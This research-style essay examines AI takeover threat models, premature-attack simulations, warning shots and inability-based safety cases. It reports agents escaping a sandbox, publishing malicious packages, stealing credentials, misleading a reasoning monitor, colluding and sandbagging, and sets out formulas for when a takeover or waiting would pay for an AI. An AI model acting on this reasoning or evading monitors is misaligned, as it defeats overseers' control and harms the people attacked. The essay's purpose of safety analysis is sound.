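Karnofsky's population of AIs would need to be stronger together than its members are alone. There is some evidence for this in hacking. Earlier research cited in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents exploited unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents. Agents can also cooperate unprompted. In July, one agent in the UK test left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

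Srinivasan and colleagues studied something that teams do worse. In one experiment, they asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost

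$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would choose between lives and money.

One experiment compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models.

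Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it, because fixing it wasn't part of their assignment. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about 4 points. The adjustment depends on labels from another AI, which knew how each run had turned out, and this may have influenced how it read the transcripts. The explanation worked less well on the recommender task.

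Neither group chats nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

A program that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money, which was the other goal, so these results aren't quite evidence that teams are incompetent. The teams lacked someone to check the whole. A group of AIs plotting against people would need that too, because parts that work separately may fail together. But the remedy takes only a few lines of instructions, so it would be unwise to count on this weakness. A leader may also share its team's faults, as Seymour Cash did.

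### Persistence and judgment

The separate incident that Anthropic re-created is the best evidence that agents can get through a long series of obstacles. A configuration error gave Mythos 5 internet access during an exercise in which it was supposed to have none. It tried several ways to open an account with the main public library of Python software until one worked, then published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic says the runs in this group of incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

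That required planning over a day or so and recovering from obvious errors, such as a refused registration. Claudius and Gemini CLI were worse at both in 2025. Agents still seem much worse at noticing errors that don't produce an error message. Mythos 5 kept working on a software project unrelated to its task, and the psychology experiment in AI Village reached 39 people before anyone dealt with its missing condition. In each case the agent could carry out the next step but didn't check whether the plan still made sense.

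For a hostile AI, this weakness would waste effort and leave evidence, but that is little comfort to anyone it attacks by mistake.

AI agents have a mixed record of concealing what they do. In the UK test, a stranger spotted the malicious code and security staff noticed the unusual traffic, both within about three days. But a monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Python incident because it also accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. None of these agents had to keep a secret for months or run its own machines, and people restocked the shelves for the shopkeeping agents, which worked the longest.

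## Would an AI know whether it was ready to act?

An AI planning a takeover in secret would eventually have to act openly. If it acted too early, it would probably fail and alert people to the danger. Some writers expect a series of such failures, which would give humanity time to respond. Others think an AI would wait until it was likely to win, so the first serious attempt would succeed. They disagree mainly about how well an AI could judge its own chances.

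### Three abilities that may not develop together

People who expect no failed attempts often separate three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. Suppose all three improve gradually, but an AI becomes good at deception and at judging its chances a few years before it can take over. During those years it knows it would lose, so it behaves well and hides what it wants. It acts only once it can win. People get no warning, even though none of its abilities improved suddenly.

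A mutiny can work the same way. Over several months, sailors may grow angrier and more of them may join the plot. But they have good reason to keep quiet until they can overpower the officers, so the captain may never see a mutiny fail before one succeeds.

The argument works only if the abilities develop in that order. To judge its chances, an AI would have to predict how governments, companies and other AIs would respond to something that has never happened. Current agents are weak at open-ended judgment, and their reliability, including how predictably they fail, has improved more slowly than their accuracy. But an AI wouldn't need a precise estimate to avoid a hopeless attempt. Most people can tell they couldn't overthrow their government, and very few try.

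There must also be no earlier period when an AI wants power and can make some attempt to gain it, but doesn't realise it will fail. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project unrelated to its task suggests that agents can start ambitious schemes before they can judge whether those schemes are worthwhile. But Mythos 5 wasn't trying to gain lasting power, so this is only indirect evidence.

A related claim is that nearly every AI system will be either too weak to do frightening damage or strong enough to win, and that the few in between will recognise their position and wait. This seems wrong for alarming acts in general. Plenty of human criminals frighten people without being able to take over a country, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real companies. The claim is more plausible for takeover attempts, which may tempt only a system that already has a good chance of succeeding.

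Critics therefore expect a different kind of warning. People lie and steal even though they can't take over the world, and AIs might do the same. One critic, writing when GPT-3 was new, gave a 90% chance that AIs would do things comparable to crimes, such as embezzling a company's money, before anyone had solved the underlying problem. They also gave a 60% chance of a major disaster that would be huge news, but only a 20% chance that an AI would try to take over and fail. These guesses assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps. People on the other side mostly accept that smaller incidents will happen, but doubt that these would make institutions much more careful.

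### The most overconfident AI acts first

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that failed attempts are very likely if many AIs want to take over. The title refers to a player in a well-known gaming video who charges at a group of monsters while his teammates are still planning, and gets the whole team killed.

In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AIs are secretly plotting. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. The estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks after preparing for the number of years it estimated, so the AI with the lowest estimate always attacks first.

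With so many AIs, the lowest estimate will be far from the average. The chance that any one AI's estimate is below four years is only about 0.135%. But the chance that at least one of the thousand goes that low is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{1000} \approx 74\%.$$

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also applies here, with overconfidence in place of success. In titotal's simulations, the first attack came most often at around 3.8 years and never close to ten. The AI that attacked first was the worst of the thousand at judging its readiness, and titotal expects it would probably be bad at conquering the world too.

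With only ten AIs, the most likely time of the first attack moves to about 7.5 years, which is still early. The first attack comes on time only if every AI estimates at least ten years, and each has an even chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is therefore one in eight with three AIs and one in 1,024 with ten. As titotal points out, there are unlikely to be as few as three AIs if each new version of a model counts as a separate one.

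In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. As the AIs improve, the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates of it falls from three years to one. In 10,000 simulations, the median first attack was 7.6 years premature and came after 1.7 years, before the best AIs could make up for the early ones' mistakes.

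The AIs could win in a version that lasted 50 years. The first AIs needed 100 years to prepare and the last needed only one, and their estimates were much more accurate relative to the time they needed. Even the overconfident early AIs expected to need so long that better ones overtook them. When the early AIs needed 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again. The AIs therefore do best when they improve quickly and the early ones recognise how far they are from being ready. AIs have improved quickly at software tasks.

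titotal invented all these numbers and warns readers not to treat the simulations as predictions. The models also leave out learning. An AI that expected to be ready in year four would presumably check its progress in year three, and might see that it was nowhere near. But it couldn't check everything. It can't find out how an army would respond to an uprising without starting one, and testing a weapon could expose it.

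Very rapid self-improvement would also undermine the argument, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker one attacked. titotal accepts this but thinks such rapid improvement is extremely unlikely. Even if it were possible, weaker AIs might attack before any system was capable enough to begin it.

### When AIs share their mistakes

titotal's models treat each AI's error as independent of the others. But a thousand copies of one AI would have learned from the same data, and might all overestimate themselves for the same reason. We can include this by splitting each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own:

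$$T_i = 10 + 2\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right).$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of years that AI number $i$ thinks it needs, $Z$ is the shared error, $\varepsilon_i$ is its own error, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two AIs' estimates. Both errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from that distribution is about −3.24 on average, so the expected time of the first attack is

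$$10 - 2 \times 3.24 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The table gives the results for four correlations. They are an illustration, since nobody has measured how closely such estimates would agree.

| Correlation between estimates | Average time of first attack | Chance that the first attack comes at ten years or later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
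| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |

If the AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the first attack from a thousand AIs would come about as late, on average, as the first from three or four AIs with independent errors. But people would have less time to prepare after that attack. The typical AI would be ready to strike about two years later, compared with about six and a half years if the errors were independent.

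Shared errors can also help people. If the shared part of the error makes every AI overconfident, all thousand would attack too early, most of them within a couple of years of one another. People would find these attacks very hard to ignore, though together they could do far more damage than one AI acting alone.

There are good reasons to expect a high correlation. Training is so expensive that most organisations will use an existing model instead of building their own, and competitors tend to copy methods that have worked. But companies train and instruct their copies for different jobs, and even identical copies can reach different conclusions, as copies of Mythos 5 did about whether a system was real. Models from different developers or generations may differ much more.

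AIs that could communicate might do better by comparing their estimates. If their errors were independent, the average of a thousand estimates would typically be within about three weeks of the right answer. Having many AIs would then make a premature attack less likely, provided that the most confident ones listened to the rest. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, averaging would hardly help, because the shared error would remain and the group could easily be wrong by two years.

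titotal doubts that the AIs would cooperate this well. They might have very different goals, and a rational AI couldn't be sure that its partners were rational too. If a group of AIs tried to restrain the reckless ones, its messages might give people a way to discover the plot, and a member could gain a lot by betraying the others. These are stronger objections for AIs from rival companies than for copies of one model. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to exchange messages and worked together on an attack.

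### Reasons to act early and reasons to wait

An AI that knew its chances exactly might still attempt a takeover that would probably fail. According to Carlsmith's 2025 essay, whether an attempt is rational for the AI depends on how much it values its best peaceful alternative, how much it would gain from taking over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it.

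A simple formula can combine these factors. Let $B$ be the value of the best peaceful alternative, $W$ the value of a successful takeover after subtracting the AI's dislike of the methods, and $F$ the value of a failed attempt. If $p$ is the chance of success and $W$ is greater than $F$, the attempt is worthwhile when

$$pW + (1-p)F > B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B-F}{W-F}.$$

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth nothing. If carrying on peacefully is worth 80, the AI should act only if its chance of success is above 80%. But if it expects its developers to retrain it and give it different goals, carrying on might be worth only 5, and it should act if its chance is above 5%. An AI that judged its chances accurately could therefore still make an attempt that would probably fail.

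The formula also shows why Carlsmith thinks many older arguments rely on takeover being easy. An AI that wanted to make a single paperclip might take over the world to double-check that it had made one, if doing so took no effort and carried no risk. But a 1% risk that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip could be enough to deter it. An AI might also get most of what it wanted by working for pay and spending the money, without the losses and risks of a war.

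At the other extreme, titotal describes an AI that values victory so highly that it would take a one-in-a-million chance of winning. titotal doesn't expect AIs that fanatical, but thinks milder versions of the same reasoning could appear. An AI that cares only about the next hour would also have little reason to wait or to worry about getting caught tomorrow. It might do serious damage, though probably without a plan for holding on to power.

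An AI that is willing to try must also decide when. If it cares only about eventual success, it should compare its chance now, $p_{\text{now}}$, with its chance later, $p_{\text{later}}$, multiplied by the probability $s$ that it lasts that long with its goals unchanged and its plans undiscovered. It should wait if

$$s \times p_{\text{later}} > p_{\text{now}}.$$

For example, an AI with a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance in a year should wait only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of surviving the year in this sense. Its chance may be lower than that, because companies replace their leading models every few months. An AI with different goals could also take over first. titotal expects the weakest AIs to be the most desperate, because they have the most to fear from replacement. One failed attack might also prompt other AIs to attack before people tightened security.

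But a new model threatens an AI's plans only if the two have different goals. If an AI expected its successors to want the same things, it could cooperate and leave the takeover to them. Successors are more likely to share its goals if developers keep using similar methods, or use the current model to help train the next one. So the similarity that makes AIs share their errors could also make them more patient. Waiting would also be attractive if people were handing more of the economy and the armed forces to AI every year, because the AI's chances would improve without any risk to it.

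Developers may also make patient AIs more common without meaning to. When they catch a model misbehaving, they usually train it to stop. This works well on careless misbehaviour, but not on misbehaviour they never notice. If they removed every clumsy schemer this way, only those good at hiding would be left, and the first attempt that got past the company's defences might come from a system strong enough to succeed. Developers could avoid this by treating each case they caught as evidence about the cases they were missing, which would require looking for the cause as well as correcting the behaviour.

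### What people would learn from a failed attempt

Even if an AI did attack too early, people might not take it seriously. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that whether an event was a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than a fact. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether the event was a narrow escape or a minor bug. People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot often mean only that they will worry once something convinces them.

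Gwern expects early attempts by AIs to look amateurish and perhaps endearing. When a small child threatens to kill someone, adults laugh, partly because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable experience with AI. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people made songs and jokes about it.

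Accident investigators often find that before a plane crashed or a steel plant exploded, the same faults had appeared many times without serious consequences. Each time, people grow more comfortable with the fault. Gwern thinks people could get used to misbehaving AI in the same way, and end up less worried after a long series of failures than they were at the start.

titotal considers this possibility and finds it unlikely unless there are only a few hostile AIs. People might dismiss one feeble attack, but surely not a series of attacks that kept getting stronger. They have also reacted strongly to disasters that killed relatively few people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident did lasting damage to nuclear power. titotal expects at least as strong a reaction if an AI deliberately killed people.

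*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons to doubt that such a reaction would help. An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a mistake that let people stop it, so any disaster that served as a warning would come from a much weaker system. People could also draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

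The other reason is that people can learn from a failure only if they understand what failed. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, and NASA went on to land astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. AI companies can't yet explain their models' behaviour in such detail. *If Anyone Builds It* also points out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak.

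Both sides cite the September 11 attacks, and their points are compatible. titotal emphasises how strongly governments responded. *If Anyone Builds It* emphasises that the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can make drastic action possible, but the action people take depends heavily on the plans they already have.

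How much attention a shock gets may depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which impressed few people other than security experts. In 2021, an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to petrol shortages and panic buying. The attack didn't reach the equipment that ran the pipeline, but Americans remembered it. An AI's failed attempt to copy itself onto another company's servers might be much more significant than a fuel shortage and get far less attention.

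One small test is how people reacted after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that by September lawmakers were demanding information from OpenAI. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a lawsuit that seeks to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

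This was a bigger response than Gwern's argument might suggest, given that nobody died. But questions, a hearing and a pending lawsuit don't by themselves restrict what a company can build. One investigator of the attack also doubted there would be another warning this clear, because future groups of agents could hide their tracks better.

One way to prepare is to decide in advance what would count as a warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. They list seven signs that people may be losing control of AI:

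- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that only seemed right in training
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

The paper also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, these signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or three or more signs in a single case. At level 5, people's means of control have broken down and corrections no longer work.

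A scale like this partly answers Gwern's objection, since people would commit themselves before there was an incident to explain away. They would still have to interpret what happened, though. Mythos 5's attack on the software project involved deception, manipulation and an attempt to hide the evidence, which might be enough for level 4. But it happened during a test and did no known harm, and such incidents are not widespread, so someone could argue for level 2.

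Settling such questions early would help, as would agreeing on what each warning level should trigger, such as an outside investigation or a pause in training. Governments would also need workable policies ready, because in a crisis they tend to choose from whatever is available. But people looking for warnings may exaggerate weak evidence, and false alarms could make the public less willing to listen. These preparations also can't detect an AI that judges its chances well and stays quiet, so a low warning level could mean either that there is little danger or that the AI is waiting.

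## Can lack of competence serve as an argument that an AI is safe?

An AI that is waiting for a good moment to do harm behaves like a harmless one, so good behaviour can't show which kind an AI is. Testing its abilities might tell people more. If an AI could not cause a catastrophe even by trying its hardest, nobody would need to work out its goals to rule one out. Developers have often relied on this inability argument, sometimes without stating it. The argument's strength depends on whether tests can show that an AI lacks an ability, and on how long the AI will continue to lack it.

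### From a named harm to a test

In industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, companies write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out what a safety case for an advanced AI might look like. They distinguish four kinds of argument. By analogy, we might believe a diamond is safe from a robber because the robber is a baby (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). For an AI, a trusted AI adviser would take the place of the security firm.

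An inability argument has to hold with all safeguards removed, just as the baby couldn't steal the diamond from an open table. In the version Clymer and colleagues describe, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer names an outcome that would be unacceptable.
2. A team of testers works out how an AI, or people using it, could bring that outcome about.
3. The testers design *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which an AI would have to be able to do if it could carry out those strategies.
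4. They do everything they can to get the AI to pass, including training it on examples of people doing the tasks.
5. If it still fails, they check that it also fails at easier versions, so that there is a margin of safety.
6. They argue that it will remain unable for as long as it is in use, and that attackers won't find much better strategies than the testers did.

For example, the unacceptable outcome might be an AI that gains destructive power on its own, perhaps by earning money online and copying itself repeatedly. As a proxy task, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking the AI to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. An AI that couldn't open an account presumably couldn't support itself online. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 kept trying to register with a public software library until it succeeded, so such a test would offer little reassurance now.

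Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) filled in the steps for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which has co-authors from what is now the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend starting with the easiest ways to do harm, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one example, a person with no technical expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in a country's critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the AI has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. The AI fails the safety test if the non-expert can do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice with its help. Researchers have to give the same challenges to real people to find out what score that corresponds to.

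This works for familiar kinds of attack, but nobody can write a test for a kind that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the AI if necessary. They admit that harm could come too quickly for this, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all. So even this template, which is meant to prove inability, depends partly on people reacting in time.

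### Why defenders like the argument

Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood reason to believe that a system won't do something. Its great advantage is that no one has to trust the AI's aims. Suppose a company says that its model knows how to make a weapon but would never help anyone do it. To check this, someone would have to consider every situation in which the model might behave differently than it did in tests, including very rare ones. If the model doesn't know how to help, no one has to consider those situations.

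Outsiders with access to the model can also check the argument by trying to get the model to do the specific tasks it is predicted to fail. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as strong evidence when the model fails by a large margin. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe however people use it.

Long plans should be the easiest to rule out. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would have to meet four requirements to cause extinction. If they are right, a tester who showed that an AI could not meet one requirement would not have to examine the other three.

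But Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as weak on scalability, meaning that it stops working as AI becomes more capable. In their example, an AI that could automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, measured by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning money to support itself and copying itself on the internet. The argument would therefore fail for the kind of AI that companies are trying to build.

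### Passing the parts and failing the whole

Testers can seldom try out an entire catastrophe, so they divide it into parts. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, for example, divides an AI's ability to spread by itself into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's systems, installing them on other machines, and continuing to run there. An AI that passes every part may still be unable to do the whole thing, and one that fails a part may still be able to.

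*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that models often don't apply abilities they have. The study gave eight models simple tasks with virtual blocks. In one task, a model had three to five blocks of unknown height and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed several to get a good estimate.

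The researchers also tested each skill separately. The models took many measurements when they only had to find the height of one block. Every model took fewer when measuring was the first step in a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any more.

To express this as a number, Everitt and colleagues compared a model's actual result with what it would achieve if it fully used the skills it had shown separately:

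$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills} - \text{random result}}.$$

Suppose a model would build towers of 15 cm on average if it stacked blocks at random, and 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skill. If its towers are actually 16.5 cm high, its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them. Most of the models scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest to it. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build.

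This gives the inability argument some support, since it means that tests of separate skills can overstate what an AI would achieve. But the models failed for lack of effort or care, which is easier to change than a missing skill. Telling one of them to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and developers have commercial reasons to train such carelessness away. The study also measured how hard models worked on an assigned task, so it can't show how hard one would work towards a goal of its own.

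These results also come from old models, dating from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those kept inventing the results of their own actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked inside an agent as it found its way across a grid. The agent had a rough internal map, and its moves mostly fitted that map. The paper concludes that watching an agent's behaviour isn't enough to understand how it pursues a goal. So an AI's failure on a test is much better evidence for a safety case if testers know why it failed.

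### Failing a part and succeeding anyway

An AI that fails at one part of a plan may find a way around it. One that can't break into a server might persuade an employee to let it in. In the UK institute's tests in July 2026, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so they didn't need the ability to open their own. An AI that couldn't copy its own weights might get them from a human thief.

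An AI needs only one route to a catastrophe, but it has to complete every step of that route. Testers can therefore rule out a route by showing that the AI lacks one ability that the route requires and that nothing else can replace. To complete the safety argument, they have to rule out every route they can think of, and then argue that they haven't missed any.

Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. A small example shows why this would help. Suppose testers have examined ten routes and are 95% sure that the AI can't follow each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right about all ten is

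$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

If their mistakes tend to occur together, the chance is higher, up to 95%. Neither figure means that a catastrophe is likely, because the AI would still have to try an open route and succeed. But Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use should be less than 0.1%. An inability argument that is 60% or 95% certain would need strong support from other arguments to meet that threshold.

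This difficulty is worse for a mass-casualty disaster, which an AI could cause in many ways, than for a lasting takeover, which seems to require long-term planning and secrecy however the AI attempts it. Lack of competence is therefore a more natural argument that an AI couldn't take over, but only if testers can measure how well it plans and keeps secrets.

### Why a low score may not mean inability

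It is easier to show that an AI can do something than that it can't. One success is enough to show that it can, while a failure might only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompts or tools. Someone who gets hold of the model after release has months to find better ones, whereas the testers may have had only a few weeks.

Clymer and colleagues think training on human examples is the best way to draw out a hidden ability. If a model fails at a task after training on many demonstrations of it, the model probably can't do the task. But there might be too few demonstrations, or the model might be able to do the task in a way they don't show. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile government might have better training material, such as a secret collection of software flaws. They recommend setting the limits low enough that a moderate improvement after the tests would not make the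 AI dangerous.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If it understood that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it, it would have a reason to fail. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this deception. They expected training on demonstrations to expose it, unless a model suddenly became much more capable. Clymer and colleagues were less sure that such training would always work, since a sufficiently advanced model might resist it.

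Even without such a plan, a model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. For example, it might not try hard on a problem it thinks is fake. Test awareness is a realistic possibility, since GPT-6 Astra usually noticed the made-up results in the UK institute's scenarios.

Sandbagging makes the argument partly circular. A test can show that a model is bad at hacking only if the model isn't hiding its skill. To rule that out, someone has to argue that the model is bad at deception, but a model that is good at deception would try to score low on tests of deception too.

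This doesn't make tests worthless, but it limits how much a good result can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can hide its abilities, and the testers' checks would expose 80% of models that could. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2\%.$$

If the checks would expose only 20% of such models, the chance falls to about 8%. The second case becomes more likely as models improve, because a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at deception.

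### How quickly a margin can close

Suppose testers do everything well and conclude that a dangerous plan would require an AI to complete tasks eight times as long as it can now. METR's measure of task length has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. With a doubling time of $D$ and a gap of $G$, the gap closes after

$$D \times \log_2 G = 3.6 \times 3 \approx 11\ \text{months}.$$

A much bigger margin adds little time, since even a 64-fold gap would close in about 22 months. Measurement error could also shorten the time substantially. If the AI's true horizon were 2.3 times the estimate, which is a realistic error, the eightfold gap would really be about 3.5-fold and would close in six and a half months. If better tools then doubled the horizon, less than three months would remain.

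The trend is measured across successive models. A model already in use doesn't double its horizon every 3.6 months, though people may get more out of it by improving the software around it. So an inability argument for one model could stay valid for years while its successor needed a different argument within months. A company relying on inability may therefore have only months to prepare that argument.

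However, task length is only a proxy for danger. An AI might reach the required length on METR's software tasks, where nobody tries to stop it, and still be very bad at keeping a human accomplice loyal. The result also depends on how reliable the AI must be. If a plan needed an 80% chance of success at each long task rather than 50%, the gap would be four to six times as large and would take seven to nine months longer to close.

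The proxy can also make an AI look too safe. An AI agent broke into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes, so a harmful task doesn't have to be long. Testers can also measure how fast AIs are improving much better than how far they are from being able to take over, because nobody knows how many hours of human work a takeover would correspond to. The "eightfold" in this example is therefore an assumption.

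### When Anthropic could no longer rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic publicly stopped relying on the inability argument for one kind of danger. It had set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models past the threshold needed stronger protections, and so did any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The company therefore had to prove that a model was incapable before relying on that as a reason for weaker protections.

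Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, though it was already improving on some weapons-related tests. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better, and according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded only that it "could not rule out" the need for the stronger protections, not that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model with filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and with more than 100 security measures, mainly to prevent theft of the weights. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company switched from an inability argument to a control argument.

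Anthropic also observed that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model is close to it. Models far from the threshold fail or pass nearly every test, but models near it get mixed results that researchers have to interpret, perhaps while the next model is already in training.

The company may have acted earlier than it needed to. The randomised trial of novices in the laboratory that summer found no clear benefit from AI, though it could have missed one. But the precaution had modest drawbacks. It used some extra computing, and the filters blocked some harmless questions by mistake. Wrongly concluding that a model couldn't help with a weapon could have done far more harm.

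The doubt about this threshold has since disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

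### What is left of the argument in 2026

Anthropic still uses inability for some dangers but not for others. The table shows its position on Mythos 5.1.

| Danger | Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 | Main reason for thinking the model safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon | It could help | Safeguards on the public version |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one | It falls short, "with some uncertainty" | Inability, backed by safeguards |
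| Automating AI research | Well below the company's own researchers | Inability |
| Causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own | The risk is low, where earlier assessments had said very low | Limited ability to act covertly, evidence about its behaviour, and monitoring |

The third row may not hold for long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets a threshold for AI research that is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was already about twofold. The two comparisons may not use exactly the same baseline, but if the baselines are close, nobody could claim to be comfortably below the threshold.

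For the last row, the argument expected under the policy changes over time. While sabotage by an AI is only plausible, a company's case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the company is expected to combine restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether an AI could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive, so that the case no longer rests on inability alone.

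In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) used the model's inability more selectively as an argument for safety. It found strong reassurance against harms that would require the model to work for a long time, very reliably and without anyone noticing, but less reassurance against other harms. This fits the difference between a takeover and a clumsy attack that still kills people, and is probably a better use of the argument than claiming that an AI is generally too incompetent to be dangerous.

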